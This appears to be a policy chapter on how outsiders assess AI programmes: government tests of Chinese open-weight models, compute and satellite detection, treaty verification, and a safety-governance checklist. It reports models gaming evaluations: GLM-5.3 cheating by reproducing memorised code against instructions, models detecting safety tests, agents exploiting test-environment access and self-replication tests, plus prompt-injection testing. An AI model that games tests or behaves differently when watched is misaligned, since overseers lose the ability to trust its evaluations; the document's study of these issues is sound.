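### How an institute tests an open-weight model

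On 16 June 2026 the state-backed Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, described its tests of the model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated three weeks later. CAISI staff downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or substitute a better-behaved version. The staff used Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of its published scores to check that they had set the model up correctly.

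CAISI then measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability with a test called ExploitBench. In each task, a model receives a flawed version of the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Across 41 such flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

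CAISI also tested how easily attackers could take control of GLM-5.2 by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model was handling as an office assistant. None of the publicly known attacks worked. The model resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the US models.

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models did. These results show only how much help a user could get by asking, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing.

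To compare models across many tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. The chance p that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimates both from its record of which models solved which tasks, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

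CAISI also estimates how much earlier the leading US models reached the same ability. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own results suggested about two. CAISI chose its tests in advance, including two whose questions are not public. The model did poorly on both, which suggests that DeepSeek's choice of tests made the model look more capable than it is.

A single ability score can hide the differences that matter most for safety. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 as about six months behind the frontier overall but only four months behind in hacking. An assessor should use the figure for the specific danger being assessed.

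### What the tests of Chinese models found

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has separately measured the hacking abilities of Chinese models. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. They also attempted "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI did little to adapt its setup to the Chinese models, so it thinks it probably underestimated their abilities slightly.

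In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never achieved the most serious result, running code of its choice on the target, while the best US models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

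Z.ai released a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US government estimated the model's lag in hacking at about four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a somewhat longer lag, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

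| Model | Examiner | Subject | Estimated lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five fields combined | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All fields tested | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated company network | Just under 7 months |
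| GLM-5.3 | US government | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates are close enough to be useful, and they imply that a danger found in a closed US model could appear in a downloadable Chinese one within about half a year. UK AISI had measured a longer gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

A model that trails on one kind of hacking can lead on another. In November the Israeli security firm A Security built web applications with deliberate flaws, which no model could have seen before. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five commercial models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security wanted to know which model worked best inside its own product, so its result is weaker evidence about the frontier.

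Examiners also need to check how a model reached its answers. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A high score in such a test may reflect memory more than skill at hacking. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had forbidden it. Failure to follow such instructions could matter more to a state programme, whose staff might give the model access to sensitive networks.

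### When the examiner is a rival government

The Chinese government could reasonably object that CAISI belongs to a department responsible for promoting American business. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in 2025, CAISI covered their adoption and censorship as well as their abilities, and warned of risks to US national security. A rival government might exaggerate a model's dangers to discourage people from using it, or its weaknesses to reassure voters.

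CAISI is independent of a Chinese programme because Beijing cannot dismiss its staff, but that does not make it impartial. The best safeguard is that others can download the same weights and repeat the tests, as governments have begun to do. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code. But all three governments are allies, so a test by a neutral country would be more persuasive.

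Some comparisons are hard for outsiders to repeat. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, notes that the top US models, which averaged 76.2% to Kimi K3's 32.2%, were unnamed. The institutes also ran the US models with some safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do, so an outsider can check Kimi K3's score but not how far it trails the US models.

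Political control over publication is a more serious problem. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. If an institute's superiors can delay a report, an assessor can't infer anything about the model from the absence of one. An institute could reduce this problem by promising to publish every evaluation within, say, 30 days.

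### Limits of testing a released model

An outside evaluation may be the only detailed evidence about a model's dangers. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review of 857 models from nine Chinese companies by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Only 31 models had published safety results of their own, and only nine of those had them by release. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US companies. The developers may have run private tests, so a missing result counts as "unknown" on this reference's scale.

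Outsiders can test only what the programme chooses to release. A national laboratory could publish a modest model every year and keep a much better one for its own staff. Testers can remove the public model's refusals to partly imitate the "helpful-only" version that staff might use, but they cannot reproduce an unreleased model's extra training or find out what computers and data the staff have connected it to.

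A model may also detect that it is being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went within a few months from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as US models. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes the finding to Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models. Such recognition makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. It does not alone prove deception, since a model can remark that a scenario looks fictional and still behave as it would in real use.

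Open weights let testers look inside a model, which helps them check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. In 2025 Anthropic found internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests. When Anthropic suppressed this activity, the model behaved worse in some cases. Outsiders could try the same with an open-weight model, although they cannot be sure they have found everything that lets it recognise a test.

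### Buildings, electricity, chips and people

Outsiders can use physical evidence to detect a programme that has released nothing. Satellite images show a data centre's size, cooling equipment, electrical substation and any generators. Epoch AI combines such images with building permits and company statements to estimate the capacity of large sites. Thermal cameras can show whether equipment is running. In 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a US campaign group, flew over xAI's data centre in Memphis and found heat coming from 33 gas turbines, although the company had applied for permission to run only 15.

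Images are much worse at showing what a data centre is for, since most large ones serve ordinary internet companies. Suppose analysts examine 200 large sites, one of which houses a secret AGI programme. Their method has a 90% chance of flagging that site and a 5% chance of flagging each of the others. They should expect to flag about ten other sites, so a flagged site has only about an 8% chance of housing the programme.

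Electricity use can also hint that a large model is being trained. When tens of thousands of chips train one model, they pause and restart together, and Meta reported in 2024 that this could instantly change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts. A grid operator might recognise such swings, although batteries can smooth them out. They would also be harder to spot if the programme generated its own power or sat beside an aluminium smelter that uses several hundred megawatts.

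Records of chip sales would be the best guide to a programme's size if they were complete, but smuggling has made them unreliable for China. At about $30,000 each, 100,000 advanced chips cost $3 billion, which is hard to keep out of every budget and customs record. Yet the Center for a New American Security, a US research institute, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips had reached China illegally the year before, with a median estimate of 140,000. The smuggled chips alone could have equipped a very large cluster. Sales records can also miss chips that a government rents abroad or buys from its own manufacturers.

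Procurement notices state what a purchase is for as well as its quantity. CSET researchers learned much about the Chinese military's use of AI from 343 equipment contracts published in 2020. Secret contracts do not appear in such collections, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing exists.

Scientists can reveal a secret project when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. An assessor could similarly look for AI researchers who join a state institute and stop publishing, or for job advertisements that ask for security clearance and experience of very large training runs. A lack of publications is weaker evidence now, though, because commercial laboratories also keep much of their research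 secret.

Developers' published papers can contain useful admissions. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* examined technical papers from Chinese laboratories and found accounts of agents exploiting network access that their test environments allowed, sometimes crashing internal systems. None of the papers described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside organisation. The developers chose what to include, so these papers can confirm some incidents but cannot rule out worse ones.

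Qian warns in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* against mistaking ambitions for achievements, or resources for useful capabilities. From above, a half-empty data centre looks much like a full one, and a government may buy chips that its engineers struggle to use.

### From electricity to training operations

If analysts know how much electricity a site uses, they can estimate how large a model it could train:

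operations = (site power ÷ power per chip) × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Suppose a site draws 150 MW, roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.5 kW if one includes its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so the site could run about 100,000 of them. Each can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice, chips spend time waiting for data and for each other, so a training run might achieve 40% of that speed. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds:

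100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 operations

The run would pass California's threshold of 10^26 after about 29 days. The next table keeps the site's power at 150 MW and changes the other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Total operations |
|---|---|
| None | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Utilisation is 20% | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| The run lasts 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| The run lasts 200 days | 6.9 × 10^26 |
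| Each chip needs 2 kW, so there are 75,000 | 2.6 × 10^26 |
| Newer chips need 2 kW and do 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second | 6.5 × 10^26 |
| Less efficient chips need 2 kW and do 8 × 10^14 operations a second | 2.1 × 10^26 |

The estimate is a product of several factors, so a few modest errors in the same direction compound into a large one. With the less efficient chips, 25% utilisation and a 50-day run, the total is about 6.5 × 10^25. With the newer chips, 50% utilisation and a 200-day run, it is about 1.6 × 10^27, or 25 times as much. Knowing the type of chip and the length of the run would narrow this range considerably.

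Even an exact total would not reveal how capable the model is, because a team with better algorithms and data can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips in under two months. At 1.5 kW each, the chips would need only about 3 MW, too little to attract a satellite analyst's attention.

The calculation also doesn't measure safeguards. Two governments could build identical 150 MW sites, and one might isolate its models from the internet and test them at every stage while the other did neither. Images of the sites and their electricity bills would look the same. An assessor can use the calculation to decide how urgently to ask about safeguards, but it should not change any grade on the evidence scale.

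### Verification by agreement

Governments that agreed to limit AI could give inspectors much better access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to check compliance. Some, such as checking satellite images and customs records, need little or no cooperation. Others require a government to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or AI developers, and the rest rely on features of the chips themselves.

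A simple agreement would require each government to declare its large data centres and the serial numbers of their chips. Inspectors could then visit, count the chips and compare them with manufacturers' records. Inspectors could start with existing technology, but they would need to protect secrets unrelated to the agreement. They could also miss anything the government had not declared. Before 1991, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme at other sites and in other buildings at a site they visited.

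*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips have computed, which counting them does not show. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model weights in their memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights, and inspectors would compare this information with the records from a sample of chips. If 1% of the chips at a site hold evidence of a forbidden run and inspectors examine 300 at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, so inspection is manageable even at a site with 100,000 chips. But inspectors must be able to trust the records, and someone must track chip sales so that a government cannot assemble a secret cluster.

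Chips can already produce signed statements about the software they are running, which cloud customers use to check that their data is safe. A government that owns the chips is much harder to guard against than a cloud company, because it can open the machines and has years to experiment. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract the secret keys these systems rely on. Chip makers would therefore have to strengthen these features against physical tampering before an arms-control agreement could depend on them.

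Checking a chip's location is simpler. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a trusted server within a 10-millisecond round trip is at most about 1,000 km of cable away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software to do this. Location checks could expose smuggling, but they would not show what a chip was doing, and a smuggler could leave the software off.

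*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes how to combine six largely independent verification approaches. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. A government that defeated one approach could still be caught by another. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI this way, but that many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or properly tested. Hastings-Woodhouse's verification project would work on these problems.

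Protected reporting needs the least new technology. A treaty could forbid retaliation, offer asylum to people who report a violation and to their families, and require every laboratory to tell its staff how to contact inspectors. Colville notes that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy, and that China's rules require serious incidents to be reported to the authorities but not to the public. A government that wanted to cheat would break its promise not to retaliate, so the reporting channel must lie outside its control. Inspectors would also need a way to check reports, because a disgruntled employee or a foreign agent could invent one.

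| Method | Usable now | Still needs research or development | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared sites | Lists of data centres and chips | Shared rules on what to declare | Leave a site off the list |
| Inspections | Visits and chip counts | Ways to inspect software without exposing secrets | Delay visits or move chips |
| Signed statements from chips | Commercial use in cloud computing | Resistance to an owner who tampers with the hardware | Extract the keys |
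| Records of training runs | Small demonstrations | Reliable records from very large clusters | Use chips that keep no records |
| Location checks | Optional software | Compulsory checks that owners cannot disable | Use older or domestic chips |
| Protected reporting | Confidential channels and asylum | Ways to check a report without exposing its source | Employ few people and watch them closely |

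### The chance of finding a hidden project

Nobody has publicly exposed a secret frontier AI programme, so estimates of the chance of detecting one must rest on modelling and judgement. Nuclear history suggests that inside information can be decisive. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. American analysts had seen a suspicious building in the Syrian desert in satellite images, but they became confident it was a nuclear reactor only after obtaining photographs from inside it in 2007, about six years after construction began.

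A project with more staff is more likely to be exposed. If each person has a 0.1% chance of exposing the project in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is 39% with 500 people and 5% with 50. If analysts also have a 40% chance each year of finding the larger project through images and electricity records, and a 30% chance of finding it through purchases, the chance that it is exposed in at least one of these three ways is about 75% in one year and 94% in two, assuming the chances are independent.

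That result is too optimistic, because a government that hides one kind of evidence well is likely to hide the others well. If there is a 30% chance that the project is so well hidden that each method has only a 5% chance of success a year, the chance of finding it within two years falls to about 74%. All these percentages are invented, but adding methods helps less than it seems to if the same precautions defeat them all.

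The cheapest useful search would start with electricity. A small team could use grid records, permits and commercial satellite images to list new power connections and generators above about 50 MW, then remove the sites whose tenants it could identify. It would check the remaining sites against chip sales, procurement notices and the careers of AI researchers. A confidential channel for insiders would help establish what a suspicious site was for. Together, these methods would have a good chance of revealing an undeclared programme with 100,000 chips in one place, even without an agreement.

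It would probably miss a 10,000-chip programme drawing 15 MW, which could still pass California's threshold within a year, or a larger one spread over many ordinary data centres. Tests of released models might provide a clue. If a state institute releases a model that seems too capable for its declared computing power, the institute may have used undeclared chips. But it may instead have found a better algorithm or trained on the outputs of a foreign company's model, so investigators would need to ask for its training records before accusing it of hiding a data centre.

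## A worked assessment of three programmes and one company

The ten-item checklist covers matters that satellite images and tests of released models cannot show, such as whether a technician may stop a training run and whether a minister can replace the people who refused permission for one. The grades below apply the checklist to two Chinese state-founded institutes, South Korea's publicly funded frontier model project, a hypothetical American project that is mostly secret, and OpenAI for comparison. They are based on the public documents named here, up to early December 2026. Assessments like this need a cut-off date because programmes can publish new policies at any time. The World Internet Conference used 31 August 2026 for its review of 24 countries.

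### Turning grades into a range

Each item is worth up to 3 points, so the highest possible total is 30. Suppose an assessor can grade five of a programme's items, with 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 9. The other five are unknown. Counting each unknown item as 0 gives a lower figure of 9, and counting each as 3 gives an upper figure of 9 + 5 × 3 = 24. The programme's range is 9 to 24 out of 30. In general:

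upper figure = lower figure + 3 × number of unknown items

The width of the range depends only on how many questions outsiders cannot answer. If a second programme also scored 9 but all ten items were known, its range would be 9 to 9, and the assessor could say with some confidence that its safeguards were weak or poorly evidenced. The first programme could be just as weak, or much better. A wide range shows that a programme is hard to assess, which is a different fault from being unsafe. Reporting the midpoint, 16.5, would hide this, because no evidence favours 16.5 over 10 or 23.

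Oddly, the rule lets a programme keep a perfect upper figure by publishing nothing. If the programme publishes a promise but keeps all its records secret, the item changes from unknown to 1, which raises the lower figure by one point and reduces the upper figure by two. Anyone making a decision about a programme, such as whether to fund it or share chips with it, should rely on the lower figure, because a programme cannot raise it by withholding information.

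### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own Intern series of models, has published the fullest safety documents of the state programmes assessed here. It wrote a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, and released the first version in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called this a significant step for China, but said Chinese evaluation work was still far less mature than American or British work.

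The framework is now in its second version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes its six stages, in which a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyses, evaluates and reduces the risks, and governs the whole process. The thresholds cover hacking, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. They come in pairs, with a "red line" for an unacceptable outcome and a "yellow line" for an early warning that calls for stronger safety measures. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the laboratory's own summary, counts both a gradual decline in human oversight and a system that actively resists its operators as loss of control.

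The laboratory's first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), uses these lines to define three zones. A model in the green zone is fit for routine use, one in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and one in the red zone calls for a halt to development or deployment. The red zone is a stopping rule on paper, but the framework is addressed to AI developers in general. As with Anthropic's advice to its industry, the laboratory can recommend the rule without promising to follow it. An assessor should look for a statement that the laboratory applies the red line to its own models and that names who would order the halt.

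The test reports have a similar limitation. The first covered seven areas, and Concordia AI carried out the biological and chemical tests. The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), covered tests of 13 models in five areas: hacking, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The researchers did not repeat the biological and chemical tests, so readers cannot tell from the report whether the newer models had become more dangerous in those fields.

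The tests are serious work. Liu and colleagues studied hacking by expanding a set of simulated targets to 32 environments, 17 of them new. They studied self-replication by examining whether an agent facing termination would copy itself to another machine. They also tested remedies and found that safety reminders gave agents only superficial protection against picking up unsafe habits from their own memory and tools. This finding matters for any programme that controls its research agents mainly through written instructions.

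The report gives versions, methods and results, so it earns a 2 for the claim that Shanghai AI Laboratory tests leading models for dangerous abilities. All 13 models came from other developers, including Alibaba, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the report is not evidence that the laboratory tests its own models before its staff use them. Concordia AI's involvement does not raise any grade to 3, because Concordia AI helped to write the framework and operates within reach of the Chinese government.

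The laboratory also releases open-weight models, which makes part of its framework hard to apply. Tse and colleagues, who work for Concordia AI and the state-backed developer Z.ai, point out that many of the framework's procedures assume the developer can restrict access to a model, watch how people use it and withdraw it. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can do none of this. They therefore want developers to set more cautious thresholds before an open release, taking into account where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope with the harm. A secret state programme, by contrast, keeps control of its model throughout, so it could follow the original framework with little adaptation and without revealing anything about the model.

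### The Chinese industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They promised to name a leader responsible for safety, set up specialised teams, and have experts attack each model before releasing or updating it. They also promised to protect training data, watch their infrastructure for intrusions, tell the public about their models' limits, and do safety research. Each company sets its own "realistic" baselines for risk, and the commitments contain no threshold at which a company must stop training or withhold a model.

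*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares the Chinese companies' commitments with those that 16 companies, mostly Western, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Much of the language matches, but the Seoul commitments centre on red lines and on what a company will do when a model reaches one, while the Chinese text has more on data, infrastructure and open-source releases. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI.

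The signers include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The commitments also cover some state-owned developers, because China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary signed. BIGAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory are not on the list, but we can infer little about either institute from this, since the alliance presented it as a list of companies.

CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) revised the 2024 text in July 2025. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, and Shanghai AI Laboratory helped release the framework. The new version adds a promise of international cooperation and more on preventing misuse in high-risk situations. But the 2024 text is stronger on loss of control, because it promised research on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots,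 a phrase missing from the new version.

Nobody outside the government's reach appears to have checked whether the signers keep these promises. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the think tank that led the work, named company disclosure and verification through tests as its next steps. In July 2025, some signers, including DeepSeek, reportedly described what they had done so far. CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, as Singer explains, so its verification could raise a state-owned signer's measure to 2 but no higher. Later in 2025, AI Frontiers still treated compliance as an open question and judged that no Chinese signer of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Z.ai, which had signed both sets, has since helped write the framework for open-weight models. That may partly meet its Seoul commitments, although the framework offers guidance to all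 developers and doesn't bind Z.ai.

The commitments could become law. Singer notes that the same alliance produced a voluntary pledge and recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, a regulator could punish a company for having no safety team, and an assessor could examine enforcement records as well as the company's commitments.

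### Safety terms in the Korean project

South Korea opened an AI safety institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body. It is not known whether the institute will test the state-funded frontier model, whether the government's investment depends on the result, or whether the money carries any other safety conditions. The AI Basic Act will impose some duties if the model is large enough, but none of them closely matches an item on the checklist.

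The project is due to start in 2027, so the government may still be able to set its terms. It could pay for its shares in instalments and withhold the next one until the safety institute had tested the newest model, including any version that only the developer's staff use. It could also require the developer to publish the results. An assessor could then give the test a 2, although the institute would not count as an independent check because the government that funds it would also own part of the developer.

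The most useful document to request is the agreement between the government and the developer. If it dealt clearly with items 1 to 6, the assessor could grade all six at once, and the range would narrow from 30 points to 12. The choice of developer also matters. Naver, for example, already has a safety framework and would bring its own promises to the project.

### The grades

| Item | BIGAI | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Korean project | Invented US project | OpenAI |
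|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff report dangerous abilities on all three triggers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2. Any technician can halt a run | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3. A board approves a safety case at every checkpoint | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Leaders cannot undo a refusal by replacing the board | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 1 | Unknown |
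| 5. A panel hears safety objections, with appeal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 1 | Unknown |
| 6. A separate team estimates the risks | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 1 |
| 7. The programme limits automated research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 1 |
| 8. Outsiders to the build estimate rivals' progress and plan a pause | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 9. The programme pays for verification research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2 | Unknown |
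| 10. No single person controls the weights, loyalties or logs | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Range out of 30 | 0–30 | 0–30 | 0–30 | 4–22 | 2–23 |

The available evidence on BIGAI concerns its purpose, and the Jamestown Foundation's account of the institute mentions no safety rules. BIGAI may have published some elsewhere, so an assessor should put all ten items to the institute as questions, starting with items 2 and 10. BIGAI wants agents that act on their own values, so it matters a great deal who can stop such an agent and who can change its values.

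Shanghai AI Laboratory gets the same range, although it has published so much, because its reports and the available descriptions of its framework deal with models and thresholds, while the checklist deals mainly with the organisation. The full text of the framework's second version is the first place to look for evidence that would change this range. If it applies the framework's procedures to the laboratory's own models, that could settle several items.

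The American project is hypothetical, so its grades only show how secrecy affects the method. Suppose Congress passes a public law creating a classified AGI project at a Department of Energy laboratory. The law adopts the board, the panel for dissenters and the open project on verification that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. All other safety rules are in a classified directive.

The law requires votes from four of five Senate-confirmed board members, so item 4 gets a 1. It also opens the dissent panel to staff and contractors and allows appeals, but the project publishes no figures on the panel's use, so item 5 gets a 1. The verification project has a public budget and results that foreign scientists can examine, so item 9 gets a 2. Item 3 gets a 0 because the law lists the same checkpoints as Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, which don't include the start of a dangerous test. The total is 4,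 with six items unknown.

If the Government Accountability Office confirmed the verification project's spending and results in a public report, item 9 would rise to 3 and the range to 5–23. Finding someone to check the project's models would be harder. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that many American agencies help govern frontier AI but none is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding whether to release them. Without any public law, the project's range would be 0–30, like those of the three real programmes.

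OpenAI gets a 0 on item 3 because it treats a full safety case as an aspiration and its published process does not require a board to approve one at each stage. It gets a 1 on item 6 because it requires a safety review before each stage and has hired outside evaluators, but it has not published their estimates alongside the actual outcomes. It gets a 1 on item 7 because it has a threshold for AI that improves itself. To earn a 2, it would have to show how much its agents speed up research and how many hours people spend reviewing their work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites OpenAI's own figure of 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day, which measures how much work the company gives to agents but not how much faster the research goes or whether anyone reads the results.

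OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the company's highest cyber threshold and announced this the next day, which is good evidence for one part of item 1. It is unclear whether staff also report at fixed intervals, so the item stays rated as unknown.

Items 8 and 9 suit a government better than a company. Leaving them out changes OpenAI's range to 2–17 out of 24, which is still very wide. Even a company that publishes long reports on its models reveals little about who inside it can block a decision.

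The checklist also misses something OpenAI does well compared with the others. If it included the claim that a developer has tested its own newest model for hacking and published the result, OpenAI would score at least a 2, while the three real state programmes would be unknown. The invented project's lower figure is higher than OpenAI's, but that should not obscure this strength, because the project's good law is also invented.

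None of the five ranges lies entirely above another, so the grades don't support a ranking. The World Internet Conference similarly warned against reading its own review of countries as a league table.

### Where two careful assessors would disagree

OpenAI's scores are the most open to disagreement, because it has published enough information to support different readings. A strict assessor might give it a 0 on item 2, because its published rule allows staff 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is false, and covers alarms from the monitoring system, not a technician's own worries. A generous assessor might give it a 2, because OpenAI stopped training several times in 2026. The records do not show whether an ordinary member of staff could have ordered those stops, so the score in the table is "unknown".

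They would also disagree about item 4. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The strict assessor would give a 0, because this showed that the company's leadership could stay in place after a refusal while the people who had refused lost their positions. The generous assessor would reply that the dispute was not about approving a model, that OpenAI has reorganised since then, and that nobody knows what would happen if its present safety committee refused permission.

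The strict assessor would also lower items 6 and 7 to 0, because the outside evaluators do not cover every checkpoint and a threshold that requires safeguards is not a ceiling on acceleration. The generous assessor would keep both at 1 and also give item 1 a 1, treating the reviews at each stage as close enough to regular reports. The strict assessor's range is then 0–15 and the generous assessor's is 5–20. They agree on the facts but disagree about how closely a company's rule has to match the wording of an item.

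The Chinese and American cases raise the same issue on a smaller scale. If an assessor treats Shanghai AI Laboratory's general advice on repeated testing as a promise about its own models, the score for item 1 becomes 1 and the range changes to 1–28. In the invented project, an assessor might object to the 0 on item 3 because the classified directive could add the checkpoint that the law leaves out. Marking item 3 as unknown changes the range to 4–25. The objection has some force, but Congress set out the board's powers in the law, and leaders can withdraw a secret directive without telling anyone.

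Two assessors can reduce these differences by agreeing on what each item requires before they look at the evidence. They should then grade separately and publish both ranges where they still differ. An average would hide the disagreement, which may be the most useful information for readers.

### If the power to stop counts double

Some readers will think that a binding power to stop matters more than, say, a budget for verification research. An assessor can test how much that weighting changes the result by counting item 4 twice, which raises the maximum score to 33.

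| Programme | Equal weights, out of 30 | Item 4 doubled, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| First example, with item 4 unknown | 9–24 | 9–27 |
| BIGAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Korean project | 0–30 | 0–33 |
| Invented US project, with item 4 at 1 | 4–22 | 5–23 |
| OpenAI, with item 4 unknown | 2–23 | 2–26 |
| OpenAI, with item 4 at 0 | 2–20 | 2–20 |

Doubling an item's weight raises both ends of the range by the item's grade if the item is known. If it is unknown, only the upper end rises, by 3 points. Doubling therefore changes less than the disagreement over OpenAI's grades, which moved its lower figure by 5 points, and far less than learning the answers to several unknown items. Assessors should look for documents before they argue about weights.

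Doubling also has a flaw where the power to stop matters most, because twice 0 is still 0 and item 3 keeps its full credit. Suppose a programme scores 20 out of 30 with every item known, including a 3 on item 3 for having a board approve each step and a 0 on item 4 for protecting that board from dismissal. Counting item 4 twice lowers the result from 67% of the maximum to 61%. Since item 3 deserves little credit when item 4 is 0, an assessor could instead cap item 3 at the grade for item 4, which lowers the score to 17 out of 30, or 57%. The cap better reflects how one safeguard depends on another, but it makes the result more sensitive to a mistake on item 4.

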